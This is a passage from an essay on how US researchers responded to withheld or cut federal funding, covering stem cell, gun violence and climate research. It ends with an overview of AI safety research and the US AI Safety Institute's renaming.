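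California could do this because stem cell research is a small field. The NIH gives the state's research institutions more than $3.5 billion a year for research in all fields. To replace that for ten years, California would have to borrow at least $35 billion.

### From the vote to the first grants

Taxpayers' groups and opponents of abortion sued to stop CIRM. They argued that the constitution did not allow unelected people to hand out tax money, and that some board members had conflicts of interest because they came from institutions that could receive grants. The courts rejected these arguments every time, but the state could not sell its bonds while the lawsuits continued, which held up the programme for two and a half years.

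| Date | Event | Months after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2004 | Voters approve Proposition 71 | 0 |
| 9 September 2005 | CIRM's board approves its first training grants but cannot pay them | 10 |
| 10 April 2006 | CIRM pays the first training grants, $12.1 million | 17 |
| 16 February 2007 | The board approves the first research grants, about $45 million | 27 |
| 16 May 2007 | The state Supreme Court refuses to hear the final appeal | 30 |
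| October 2007 | The state sells the first bonds | 35 |

UCSF (2006), one of the 16 institutions that received training grants, blamed the litigation for the seven-month wait between approval and payment. CIRM eventually paid with borrowed money. Six philanthropic organisations bought $14 million of "bond anticipation notes", short-term loans that the state would repay from its bond sales (CIRM, 2006). By November the agency had sold $31 million of notes, and Schwarzenegger had ordered a $150 million loan from the state's general budget, according to CIRM's *$181 Million Headed For Stem Cell Institute* (2006).

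The state loan paid for the first research grants, McCook reported in *The Scientist*. CIRM had planned to approve up to 30 of them, worth $24 million, in August 2006. It approved the grants six months late but nearly doubled the total amount, and said 30 of the recipients were new to stem cell research. A month later, the board approved 29 of 70 applications for larger grants to established scientists, worth $74.6 million over four years (CIRM 2007).

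The state appeals court ruled unanimously for CIRM in February (CIRM's *California Stem Cell Project Prevails* (2007)), and the ruling became final in May, when the Supreme Court refused to review it (Dalton's *California stem-cell program clears legal hurdle* (2007)). BioWorld reported that when the case ended, CIRM had approved more than $158 million in grants but had not yet paid most of it, and that much of the first $250 million of bonds would go to repaying loans.

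The lawsuits caused only part of the delay. Connecticut passed its stem cell law in June 2005 and made its first awards in 2006. Maryland and New York, which also started from nothing, made their first awards the year after their laws passed. A new agency has to hire staff, write rules and find reviewers, so California would probably have needed about a year even without the lawsuits.

Supporters also took more than three years after Bush's speech to put the measure to voters. CIRM approved its first research grants five and a half years after the speech, by which time the worst of the American shortfall was over.

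### Who decided where the money went

Proposition 71 gave control of CIRM to a 29-member board. Nine seats went to executives of the University of California, four to other research institutions, four to life science companies and ten to representatives of patients' groups. The chair and vice-chair filled the other two. Legislators could not change the arrangement for about three years, and after that they needed the votes of 70% of each chamber and the governor's signature.

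The measure's drafters had good reasons for this. They expected hostile politicians and wanted board members who understood the research or urgently needed its results. But those members stood to gain from the board's decisions. In August 2012, 14 of the 28 sitting members worked at institutions that received CIRM grants, according to the Institute of Medicine's *CIRM's Governance Structure* (2013).

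CIRM requested this review and paid $700,000 for it (California Healthline, *IOM Report*). The reviewers released their findings in December 2012 (Harrison (2013), in *Institute of Medicine Committee Report on CIRM*), though the published volume is dated 2013. They praised the research programme but wanted most board members to be independent of both the universities and the patients' groups. They found no improper behaviour by board members, but they had not looked for it.

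The reviewers worried mainly about unconscious bias. A board member whose child has diabetes may sincerely overrate a diabetes project. CIRM required members to withdraw from decisions that affected their own financial interests, but it had no policy on personal interests like this one. Withdrawal also works poorly when half the board has a conflict, because only the remaining members can then decide.

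The board also did work that most agencies leave to their staff. Applicants could petition it to overturn the scientific reviewers' recommendations, and 32% of these petitions had succeeded by October 2012. The reviewers thought this undermined peer review. In a 2011 survey, 90% of board members said the board was too involved in running the agency.

The California Stem Cell Report, a blog that follows the agency, later calculated that 79% of the money, $2.1 billion, had gone to institutions linked to board members. That figure alone is weak evidence of favouritism, because Proposition 71 reserved seats for the state's leading research universities, which would have won most of the grants under any fair system. A better test would compare how often the board overruled its reviewers in favour of linked and unlinked institutions. An independent board does not prevent every problem either. Texas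 runs a $3 billion cancer research programme modelled partly on CIRM, and nobody on its board worked at an institution that received its grants. The programme's chief scientist still resigned in 2012 in protest at how the programme had reviewed a project.

CIRM refused to widen its definition of a conflict of interest to cover personal interests, according to the California State Controller's Office's *Comparison of the Institute of Medicine, Moss Adams Performance Audit*. In 2013, however, its board agreed that members from institutions eligible for grants would stop voting on grants.

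### Why voters nearly refused the second time

By 2019 CIRM had committed almost all of its money. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 14, which authorised another $5.5 billion in bonds for the agency. The state's Legislative Analyst put the cost at about $7.8 billion with interest. The measure won 51% of the vote, eight percentage points less than Proposition 71.

By 2020, President Obama had ended Bush's rule, so CIRM was no longer replacing money the federal government refused to provide, and California was in a pandemic and a recession. The 2004 campaign had also promised cures. In a television advertisement, the actor Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, told viewers that the research "could save the life of someone you love". Sixteen years later, no CIRM-funded treatment based on embryonic stem cells was on the market.

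The agency had felt this pressure for years. In 2014 a new president, C. Randal Mills, told scientists that CIRM would judge a project by whether it brought a stem cell treatment to patients sooner. Lytal counts at least 64 clinical trials that the agency funded, but also describes the change as an abrupt turn away from training and basic research. Substitute funding therefore came with its own political obligations, because CIRM could ignore the White House but had to persuade voters that their money had been well spent.

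Proposition 14 also enlarged the board from 29 members to 35, although the Institute of Medicine had advised the state not to make it bigger.

### The other states

Five other states set up programmes specifically for stem cell research that covered embryonic cells. The Institute of Medicine compared the four largest of the six state programmes:

| State | Commitment | First awards | Awarded by August 2012 | Source of the money |
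|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $3 billion over about 10 years | 2006 | About $1.6 billion | Bonds |
| New York | $600 million over 11 years | 2008 | About $221 million | Annual budget |
| Maryland | No fixed sum | 2007 | About $91 million | Annual budget |
| Connecticut | $100 million over 10 years | 2006 | About $69 million | Annual budget, mostly from a legal settlement with tobacco companies |

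New Jersey and Illinois spent about $15 million each and then stopped making awards. By August 2012 the six states had awarded about $2 billion, 80% of it from California.

New York paid for some work that California's rules discouraged. Some researchers wanted to make stem cell lines by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into a human egg, but few women would donate eggs without payment. New York let its grantees pay donors, which CIRM did not allow.

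Scientists in other states often got no replacement money. Furman and colleagues note that Louisiana banned the use or destruction of embryos for any purpose, and that South Dakota, Kansas and Nebraska also passed restrictive laws. These states had no large stem cell programmes, so the laws probably did the field little harm. But a biologist in Louisiana could not replace federal money with state money, and a private donor could not legally pay her to make a new embryonic stem cell line there.

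### Did state money bring American research back?

Vakili and colleagues provide the best evidence that state funding increased research on human embryonic stem cells. They compared five states that began funding it in 2005 or 2006 (California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey), two that began in 2007 or 2008 (Maryland and New York), and the rest, which never did. The number of papers followed similar trends in all three groups until about 2007, then rose steeply in the first group and fell in the states that never funded the research. In Maryland and New York, it dipped and then recovered once their grants began.

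The recovery in Maryland and New York is the most persuasive part of this pattern. Paper output in both states fell, then rose when the money came, which would be unexpected if the states had chosen to fund research that was already about to grow.

However, Furman and colleagues' results make it hard to credit the states with the national recovery. The shortfall they found was already shrinking in 2004, but no state had paid a research grant before December 2005, and the first papers would have taken at least another six months. CIRM approved its first research grants in February 2007, so few papers from them can have appeared before the end of that year, the last in the study.

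So something other than state money started the recovery. Federal money may have helped, because the NIH was spending more on the approved lines. Furman and colleagues cite $24 million in 2005, compared with the $88 million for FY2008. The two figures come from different sources, though, and may not count the same projects. Scientists also needed time to learn to grow the cells, find foreign partners and raise private money, and by 2004 many had done so.

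The two studies are compatible if state money had its effect later. Furman and colleagues measure how far the United States fell behind other countries up to 2007, while Vakili and colleagues measure which parts of the country produced the papers up to 2011. State grants came too late to start the recovery, but they could well have kept American output high after 2007.

It is also unclear how much of the difference between states the grants caused. Massachusetts produced 12% of the American papers in Vakili's data and counts as an early-funding state, but the Institute of Medicine does not list it among the states with a dedicated stem cell programme. Harvard, which is in Massachusetts, was raising large private gifts at the time, so the papers that Vakili and colleagues credit to state funding may partly reflect those gifts.

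Some of the difference may also come from scientists who moved. If two states each have ten laboratories that publish one paper a year, and two laboratories move from one state to the other, the states' totals become 12 and 8, but the national total is still 20. CIRM paid for such moves. It gave the biologist Andrew McMahon $5.7 million when he left Harvard for USC, though he moved after the period that Vakili and colleagues studied. In 2009, a state commission credited CIRM with attracting researchers from the rest of the country and abroad.

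Vakili and colleagues also compare the states only on embryonic stem cell papers. California may have been gaining on other states in every branch of biology. Ruling this out would require comparing the same groups of states on papers about RNA interference or adult stem cells, as they did for countries.

State money probably explains much of where the research happened after 2007 and some of how much was done, but it does not explain why the worst of the shortfall ended in 2004.

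### Harvard's private laboratories

Private donors moved faster than the states. In March 2004 Douglas Melton's group at Harvard announced 17 new embryonic stem cell lines, which it had made without federal money and offered to other scientists. Researchers could then get about as many lines from the NIH's list.

Harvard founded the Harvard Stem Cell Institute the same year to connect researchers across the university and its hospitals. Furman and colleagues report that by 2006 the institute had received about $50 million from donors. It gave out nearly $1.8 million in research grants in 2005 and $15.6 million in 2009, including part of a five-year, $25 million agreement with the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Its 2009 grants alone were about as much as New Jersey or Illinois spent in total.

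Several Harvard professors ran a second laboratory to keep this work apart from their federal grants. Less wealthy universities had fewer donors, and a separate laboratory would cost them more per scientist because fewer scientists would share it. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory with its own microscopes, incubators and accounts costs $2 million to set up. If 20 research groups share it, each group's share is $100,000, but a university with only one interested biologist would have to find the whole $2 million for her. A donor who wanted results could do more with the money at Harvard. This helps explain why universities outside the top 25 recovered more slowly.

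Furman and colleagues could not find reliable totals for private funding, but judged from public pledges and company spending that private money for human embryonic stem cell research roughly matched public money in the years after the rule. Several institutions, including Cornell, Johns Hopkins and Stanford, received pledges of more than $10 million each. Furman and colleagues warn that private money may replace federal money this way only at a few institutions and in fields as small as this one.

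State and private money often paid for the same projects. In 2008 CIRM awarded $271 million for 12 research buildings, and universities raised the rest of the cost. USC's building cost $80 million, including $27 million from CIRM and $30 million from the Eli and Edythe Broad Foundation. The Institute of Medicine estimates that CIRM's grants attracted more than $1 billion in private and institutional money, mostly for buildings, but some donors might have given without the grants. The buildings gave scientists space where federal restrictions did not apply. USC's opened in 2010, the year after Obama lifted Bush's limit on federal stem cell funding.

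### Gun research waited two decades

Nobody set up a replacement for the CDC's gun programme in the years after 1996. A few foundations, above all the Joyce Foundation in Chicago, paid for individual studies. Garen Wintemute, an emergency physician at the University of California, Davis, put more than $1 million of his own money into his research. Many of the gun papers published in these years listed no funding, so the main substitute was often the researchers' time, which their universities paid for.

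California was the first state to create a publicly funded centre for gun violence research. The legislature provided $5 million over five years, and the centre opened at Davis in 2017 under Wintemute. New Jersey followed in 2018 with $2 million for a centre at Rutgers University. The CDC's old programme had cost $2.6 million a year, so California was paying less than half as much, even before adjusting for inflation.

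The largest private effort also began in 2018. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of Laura and John Arnold, gave $20 million to start the National Collaborative on Gun Violence Research, which the research organisation RAND administers. The Collaborative hoped to raise $50 million in total. It announced its first awards, worth nearly $10 million, in July 2019, and Congress provided $25 million for FY2020 a few months later. Since then, the federal government has provided more each year than the Arnolds' initial $20 million.

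Stem cell researchers could offer the prospect of a cure to a large number of patients and their families, and companies hoped to sell the treatments. Gun researchers could offer evidence that might or might not support a law, and nobody could patent it. These differences probably explain more of the gap in private money than the size of the federal cut does, because a large foundation could easily have replaced what the CDC had spent on gun research.

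### Satellites that donors paid for

In December 2016, shortly after Donald Trump's first election, Governor Jerry Brown told an audience of earth scientists that if Trump turned off the satellites, "California will launch its own damn satellite". The state joined a partnership that became Carbon Mapper, a non-profit organisation that finds large leaks of methane and carbon dioxide. Philanthropists committed about $100 million to its first phase, and the first satellite launched in August 2024, almost eight years after Brown's speech. Although donors paid for much of the project, it relied on federal expertise, because NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had designed the satellite's instrument.

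The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, built its own satellite, MethaneSAT, which cost $88 million and measured methane from oil and gas fields. The group announced the project in 2018, launched the satellite in March 2024 and lost contact with it in June 2025, 15 months into a planned five-year mission.

Both satellites did something useful that NASA's did not do in the same way, and their backers did not present them as a replacement for NASA's programme. Both were also cheap by comparison, and MethaneSAT's total cost was about 4% of what Congress gave NASA Earth Science for FY2024 alone. But the Environmental Defense Fund had only one satellite, while NASA has many in orbit, so NASA can lose one and continue its other measurements, and Congress may pay for a successor.

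The table compares the three fields, but the federal column shows different kinds of loss. Bush's stem cell rule did not cancel a set amount of funding, and Congress still appropriated most of the climate money.

| Field | Federal money lost or withheld | Main substitute funding | Delay | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human embryonic stem cells | All grants for work on lines made after 9 August 2001, until 2009; no reliable estimate of the amount | About $2 billion from six states by August 2012, for all kinds of stem cells; at least tens of millions from private donors | Over 4 years to the first state grants; 5½ years to California's first research grants | Universities in six states; wealthy universities elsewhere |
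| Gun violence | $2.6 million a year at the CDC from FY1997, with little federal money from other sources | $5 million from California, $2 million from New Jersey, at least $20 million for the National Collaborative | 21 years to California's centre; 23 years to the Collaborative's first awards | Davis, Rutgers and the winners of the Collaborative's competitions |
| Climate science | Part of the $1.4 billion the NSF withheld across all fields in FY2026; cancelled contracts and lost staff | $88 million for MethaneSAT; about $100 million for Carbon Mapper | 6 to 8 years from announcement to launch | Two non-profit organisations and their partners |

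Most of the losses in federal funding for climate science date from 2025 and 2026, so donors have had little time to respond. The satellites show how long a large private project takes, but work on them began years before those losses.

### What donors could not supply

Donors can pay for a single study more easily than for the data that hundreds of studies use. Around 2000, several foundations paid Harvard researchers to test a system that combined death certificates, police reports and coroners' records on violent deaths. The test succeeded, and the CDC began building a national version in 2002. It took until 2018 to bring in every state, because each one has its own laws and record-keepers. The foundations could show that the system was useful, but they could not have paid to run it in fifty states indefinitely. Donors also cannot buy trafficking researchers access to data that the law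 restricts. Since 2003, a separate rider has limited what the federal firearms agency may release from its records of guns that police recover and trace.

Training is also hard to fund with gifts, since a student who starts a doctorate needs about five years of support and then a job in the field. CIRM made training its first priority, and could do so because it knew it would have money for about a decade. It paid USC and the affiliated children's hospital $13 million to train doctoral students and young doctors. A state with guaranteed money is therefore a much better substitute for federal training support than a foundation that renews its grants every two or three years. Even so, the Institute of Medicine noted that ten years is short compared with a scientific career, and that the people California had recruited did not know what would happen to them when the bond money ran out.

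Long-term records need funding every year, and few donors want to keep paying for the same measurement for decades. One exception is the record of carbon dioxide that Charles David Keeling began at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. When federal support for it weakened, his son Ralph, who had taken it over, appealed to the public, and in 2014 Eric and Wendy Schmidt gave $500,000 to help continue it. But the record is famous and cheap, and the observatory that houses Keeling's instruments belongs to NOAA. Most of the government's records have no such following, and many depend on satellites that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

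Private money also affects whether people believe the results. Gun-rights groups often dismiss research from Johns Hopkins because Michael Bloomberg, the university's largest donor, also founded Everytown for Gun Safety. The connection doesn't show that the research is wrong, but it gives sceptical legislators a reason to ignore it. Federal money does not guarantee trust either, since the same groups accused the CDC of campaigning. But a federal agency must publish its rules, follow peer review and answer to Congress, where both parties can question it. Foundations have no such duties, and California's voters gave CIRM's board unusual protection from the state legislature.

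In the stem cell dispute, private gifts such as those to Harvard had one moral advantage over public money, because they did not make opponents of the research pay for it. The 41% of Californians who voted against Proposition 71 must help repay its bonds.

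## What did researchers do when their funding became uncertain?

Most researchers who feared for their federal money stayed in their fields and changed how they worked. They bought second sets of equipment, took risky words out of proposals, or postponed the projects most likely to cause trouble. Fewer sued, moved abroad or gave up research. Much of the evidence comes from surveys, which tend to miss people who had already left.

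### A second laboratory

In 2007, one laboratory at Children's Hospital Boston had a "nonpresidential" section for stem cell lines created after President Bush's cut-off date. Hall (2007) visited it and, in *Science That the Government Doesn't Want to Exist*, describes "NP" stickers on the incubator, microscopes, boxes of gloves and even wastebaskets. The stickers distinguished these items from those bought with federal grants.

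In *Stem cell sticker shock*, Boston Herald reporter Jay Fitzgerald described two cryostats, machines that slice frozen tissue, side by side in a Harvard laboratory. Each cost about $35,000, and the lab had the second only because it wasn't allowed to use the first on newer cell lines. Harvard also put stickers on staplers, according to Inside Higher Ed. Children's Hospital hired a financial manager, at a salary of about $50,000, to keep the two sets of expenses separate in case of an audit. Researchers told Fitzgerald that duplication cost millions of dollars, but nobody had an exact total.

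Some of this spending was unnecessary. CBS News' *White House Clarifies Stem Cell Rules* reported that some scientists had already set up new laboratories by the time the NIH confirmed, in March 2002, that separate accounts were enough. Equipment bought with federal money stayed off limits, though UC San Diego's *Use of Federally Funded Equipment for Stem Cell Research* (2007) allowed an exception if the university first took steps to release the government's interest in an item.

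The University of Minnesota had to duplicate little equipment, because many of its embryonic stem cell researchers and their equipment were new. It still had to subtract the cost of lighting their rooms from what it charged the government. Established scientists with years of federal grants had the most to duplicate, though they also found it easiest to attract donors.

No survey counted the duplicate laboratories. Some scientists who could have had one decided it was too much trouble. In *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage, a well-known neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in California, told Wilkie that he was "limiting my effort in this field" because the work took time and resources from his other projects.

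### Rewording the proposal

The best study of how scientists respond to political attack concerns NIH grants that were challenged but never cancelled. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed that Congress withdraw funding for five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. He argued that research on devastating diseases deserved public money much more. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. That October, Republicans in Congress asked the NIH's director to justify ten grants, and a committee employee then mistakenly sent him a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant on it.

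In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008), a sociologist at Rutgers University, asked the researchers two to three years later what they had done since. Kempner interviewed 30 of them and sent a survey to all 162 whose grants had been on the list or under attack in Congress. Eighty-two (51%) replied.

| Response to the controversy | Share of the 82 who replied |
|---|---|
| Removed potentially controversial words from later proposals | 51% |
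| Dropped a study, or chose not to renew one | 17% |
| Reframed a study to make it less sensitive | 7% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside the NIH | 25% |
| Changed career or country | 5% (four people) |

Researchers deleted words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange". One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". The NIH staff who advise applicants often recommended such changes. Most of the researchers considered them cosmetic, but a few said that following the staff's suggestions would have meant doing a different project. Researchers who were proud to be on the list also censored themselves.

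Although a quarter said they were more likely to look elsewhere for money, 74 of the 82 had already applied to the NIH again. They explained that only federal grants were large enough for their projects.

Kempner had no comparison group, and people do not always remember accurately why they changed a proposal. She says the study cannot show that the controversy caused the changes. About 42 people said they had removed words, but 80 of the 162 people in the sample did not reply. The true share would be 26% if none of those 80 had removed words and 75% if all of them had. Three people refused to take part because they feared the data might be subpoenaed, while eight were enthusiastic about the study, so the bias could run in either direction.

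Climate scientists also seem to have reworded their grant proposals. In 2017 NPR counted the new NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" in the title or summary and found about 40% fewer than the year before. NPR also spoke to scientists who were avoiding the phrase. The count cannot show how much of the drop was rewording and how much was a real loss of projects.

Kempner describes the same problem in sex research. Once scientists remove the words that identify their subject, nobody can tell from a search of the grant database whether funding for it has fallen. Congress and the public also find it harder to learn what they are paying for, which is the opposite of what the critics wanted. Rewording is free and probably protects a grant from a keyword search, but it does little against an official who reads the whole proposal.

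### Postponing or changing the subject

Judge Lamberth's August 2010 injunction stopped federal funding of embryonic stem cell research for only a few weeks. That November, Aaron Levine of the Georgia Institute of Technology surveyed 370 American stem cell scientists about the injunction's effects.

California Healthline's *Survey* reports that 50 of the 370 respondents (14%) were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell research, 34 (9%) were moving away from it, and 44 (12%) said that uncertainty about policy was hindering their work. The shares were probably higher among embryonic stem cell scientists, because the 370 included scientists who worked only with other kinds of stem cells. Some respondents may have given more than one of these answers, so the three numbers cannot be added together.

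The publisher's summary, *Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* (2011), adds that scientists were more likely to report a substantial impact from the continuing uncertainty than from the halt. This makes sense because a laboratory can survive a few weeks without new grants, but hiring someone for three years is risky if an appeals court may end the funding in six months. Levine's results contradict Lamberth's statement that his order would have little effect on these scientists.

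Surveys like this attract people with something to complain about, and stem cell scientists knew that reports of harm would help their side in the lawsuit. Levine also asked about plans, which people can change. But the survey may have missed some harm too, because a scientist who had given up stem cell research years earlier would probably not have been on his list. I trust the survey to show that the injunction disrupted a substantial minority, but not to measure that minority to within a few percentage points.

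Comparing states within the survey is more useful, because exaggeration should be about equally common in each. *Policy Uncertainty, Ethical Controversy and Emerging Technologies* (Levine, 2013) found that scientists in states that paid for stem cell research were much less likely to say that federal uncertainty was affecting their plans. State laws that permitted or encouraged the research without paying for it made no discernible difference. States with generous programmes also tend to have rich universities, which could explain part of the contrast.

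After the injunction, California's stem cell agency, CIRM, published comments from its grantees in *California stem cell scientists comment on the federal funding fracas*. One scientist who had not yet used embryonic cells would abandon the idea if the NIH did not pay for it. Another wrote, "For the millionth time, I find myself being thankful for CIRM." CIRM chose which comments to print, but together they suggest that state money most helped scientists who had already started.

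In 2008 and 2009, most scientists who took up reprogrammed cells still needed embryonic cells, even though the new method looked like an obvious alternative. Stanford Medicine (2011) describes a study of senior authors on papers from those years, which found that 55 had published with both kinds of cell and only 14 with reprogrammed cells alone. A ban on embryonic cells would therefore have hurt both kinds of work.

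### Moving abroad

Few American scientists emigrated over stem cells. The best-known was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge in 2001. Leo Furcht, then president of a federation of American biology societies, told Inside Higher Ed in 2006 that some scientists had left, but added, "I don't think it's been a mass exodus." Many others got access to newer lines by working with foreign colleagues, which was much easier than moving. One of Kempner's 82 respondents had left the country.

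In June 2017, hours after Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, French President Emmanuel Macron invited American climate scientists to move to France. His programme, "Make Our Planet Great Again", offered grants of up to €1.5 million. Thirteen of the first 18 winners worked in the United States, though not all of them were American. France eventually gave grants to a little over 40 researchers from around the world.

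European efforts to recruit scientists from abroad grew after January 2025. Aix-Marseille University set aside €15 million for about 15 scientists from the United States, received almost 300 applications, and presented its first eight recruits in June 2025. Austria's academy of sciences awarded fellowships to 25 researchers from American institutions. In May 2025, the European Commission promised €500 million over three years to attract scientists from anywhere in the world.

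These programmes can recruit only a small part of the American research workforce. Marseille's budget works out at €1 million per scientist. At that price, the Commission's €500 million would pay for 500 scientists, about one for every 600 researchers the NIH supports.

Far more people said they might leave. In a March 2025 poll by the journal *Nature*, three-quarters of about 1,600 scientists were considering it. Readers chose whether to take part, so unhappy scientists were probably overrepresented. Considering a move is also easier than making one, which requires a job offer and a visa, and often means lower pay and a new job for a partner. Nobody has a reliable count of the scientists who moved without one of these programmes, so the dozens of known recruits are a minimum.

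### Copying the data

Unlike most stem cell and gun researchers, climate researchers worried about losing access to their data, because the government holds many of the records they use. After the 2016 election, volunteers in Toronto, Philadelphia and dozens of other cities met to copy federal environmental data, either before Trump took office or soon afterwards. Librarians at the University of Pennsylvania helped organise the effort, and a new group, the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, began to monitor federal websites.

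The mass deletion they feared did not happen in Trump's first term. Agencies mostly left the data alone but changed the web pages around it. Members of the group later estimated that use of the term "climate change" on federal environmental websites fell by 38% between 2016 and 2020.

The volunteers' preparations proved more useful in 2025. In February the Environmental Protection Agency took down a mapping tool that showed where pollution and poverty coincide, and a coalition that included the same group put a working copy online. Harvard Law School's library released copies of more than 311,000 datasets from the government's main data catalogue. They took up about 16 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. In June the global change programme's website went offline, along with all the past national assessments, but copies existed elsewhere.

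Copying a dataset is easy, but keeping it current takes continuing work. In May 2025 NOAA stopped updating its list of weather disasters that had each cost at least a billion dollars. To add new disasters, somebody had to collect insurance and damage records and apply the same method every year. Climate Central, a non-profit organisation, hired Adam Smith, the scientist who had run the list at NOAA, and resumed the updates that October. This worked because the list needed one expert and data that others still collected.

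### Suing the agencies

In April 2025 the American Public Health Association sued the NIH over cancelled grants, together with a union that represents many researchers, a reproductive health organisation and individual scientists. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which helped represent them, describes the case in *APHA v. NIH*. The NIH's directives disfavoured subjects including diversity, gender identity and vaccine hesitancy, according to *NIH Grants Termination* by CSPI, whose president was one of the plaintiffs. A group of states brought a similar case.

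In June Judge William Young ruled that the directives were illegal and ordered the NIH to restore the grants at issue. Law360's *American Public Health Association, et al v. National Institutes of Health* reports that the government asked the Supreme Court to let it resume terminating $783 million in grants. The Court agreed in August, reasoning that claims for grant money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. It left in place Young's ruling that the directives were unlawful, but the plaintiffs still had no secure right to the money.

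Researchers did better with applications that the NIH had frozen, rejected or withdrawn under the directives. *Legal Actions Yield Positive Results for NIH Grantees* (Seger, 2026) explains that in a settlement of 29 December 2025, the agency agreed to put these applications through its standard peer review and decide them all by 31 July 2026. The settlement, the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order* (2025), does not promise awards, and the NIH admitted no liability. An ACLU spokesperson told the journalist Phie Jacobs that the agency had already approved the vast majority of requests to continue existing grants, but applicants for new grants could wait up to seven months longer.

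Scientists at the University of California won more direct relief. Law professors at Berkeley helped them bring a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everybody in the same position. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered the NSF to restore about 300 suspended grants, worth $108 million, at the university's Los Angeles campus. In September she ordered the NIH to restore about $500 million there. The Supreme Court left an injunction in this case standing in November 2026.

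To sue, researchers need lawyers who will work without payment and plaintiffs willing to be named in a case against an agency whose funding they may need for the rest of their careers. Lawsuits are also slow. The last deadline in the settlement was nearly 16 months after the first NIH lawsuit, and few laboratories can pay their staff for that long without a grant. Researchers can also sue to stop other researchers' funding, as the two adult stem cell scientists did in 2009.

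### Leaving, or never starting

Four of Kempner's 82 respondents said the controversy had changed their careers. One emigrated, two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, and one left academic research. Five per cent is high given that nobody had lost a grant. But everyone in the study had already won an NIH grant, so it could not include students who chose another subject because of the controversy.

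There is more evidence from gun research about people who never entered the field. In 2015 Michael Levas, a young Milwaukee doctor drawn to the subject, called it "a dead end" in an Associated Press story reprinted by the Juneau Empire, *Are gun violence researchers becoming an endangered species?* Others worried about death threats or doubted that Congress would act on any findings. Alexander McCourt of Johns Hopkins told The Politic that new doctoral students had avoided the topic because there was no government money for it. His colleague Cassandra Crifasi estimated in Wexler's *Gun Shy* that the country had only 30 dedicated gun policy researchers. She pointed out that the field had no federal training grants and no NIH early-career awards.

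Publication records offer a partial check on these recollections, which come from people who wanted more funding. Wiebe's unreviewed study, *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations* (2024), traced who had introduced whom to public health research on guns. It counted authors as founders if they began without a senior colleague who had already led a gun paper. There were 14 founders by 1990, and another 17 appeared in the 1990s, 17 in the 2000s and 31 in the 2010s.

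Scientists evidently kept entering the field after the Dickey Amendment, but no faster than before, and the number of newcomers rose only in the decade when gun research as a whole began to grow again. Few of them built lasting groups, and only 35% of the founders' protégés went on to introduce someone else to the field. Wiebe has no figures for other fields, where protégés may be as unlikely to bring in others. Also, a paper's senior author did not always train the person who wrote it.

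Young researchers are also the first to lose their places when existing funding stops. Eric Roberts of the University of Pennsylvania received two years of a five-year grant from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, then nothing for a year. The Spokesman-Review's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* reports that his project had to lay off its postdoctoral researcher. Emory University kept paying the people already in its training programme but could not admit new ones. Roberts and his counterpart at Emory still had their university posts.

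### Which responses kept the research going?

| Response | Did the research continue? | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Second laboratory | Yes, at a higher cost | Universities with donors or state money |
| Rewording | Usually, but out of public view | Anyone |
| Postponing or changing the subject | No, or only later | Scientists with other projects |
| Moving abroad | Yes, in another country | The few with an offer |
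| Copying data | Existing records survived, but new measurements needed other money | Libraries and volunteers |
| Lawsuit | Partly, and often late | Members of a large organisation or a protected class |
| Leaving | No | People with another job to go to, though some had no choice |

Second laboratories did the most to keep disputed work going in the United States, but they depended on someone else replacing the federal money. This fits Levine's comparison of states, in which permission alone made no difference to scientists' plans.

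Rewording was the most common response anyone has measured, and the hardest to judge, because the grant database doesn't show whether a scientist carried out the same study under a duller title or quietly left out the people she most wanted to study. In the first case the country loses only some openness, but in the second it loses the research as well.

Professors with permanent posts could use nearly all of these methods, or simply wait. Doctoral students could not build a laboratory, had little reason to fight for a field they had not yet joined, and could easily choose another subject. As a result, a field can keep its leading scientists through a funding dispute and still have too few people to replace them.

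## How closely does AI safety research resemble these fields?

The federal government pays for a much smaller share of AI safety research than of climate science, so a federal cut would remove less of the field. Companies matter far more, because they own the systems that researchers want to study and employ many of the researchers. The lessons from the older fields therefore apply best to the government's own testing centre and to university scientists without company funding.

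### What AI safety researchers do

Engineers train modern AI systems on huge amounts of data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict how a system will behave afterwards. AI safety researchers try to find out what it might do and to keep it from causing serious harm. Some test whether it could help somebody break into a computer network or make a pathogen. Others work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend, or on interpretability, which means working out from its internal calculations why it gave a certain answer. Still others assume that alignment may fail and design monitors to catch and block dangerous actions.

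The methods of AI safety research are still immature. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, that nobody has a standard way to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks without human prompting. Older tests checked only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Researchers have to examine every step to see whether the agent made a serious mistake along the way.

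People also disagree about what counts as AI safety research. Teaching a chatbot to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company can call this work safety research or product development. Some researchers who study unfair treatment by AI systems think that talk of future catastrophes draws money away from work on present harms. As with gun research, an estimate of total spending depends on which work is counted.

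### What the federal government pays

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. On 3 June 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". Carvao (2025) thought the announcement shifted the emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found it somewhat contradictory to promise both national-security standards and freedom from them.

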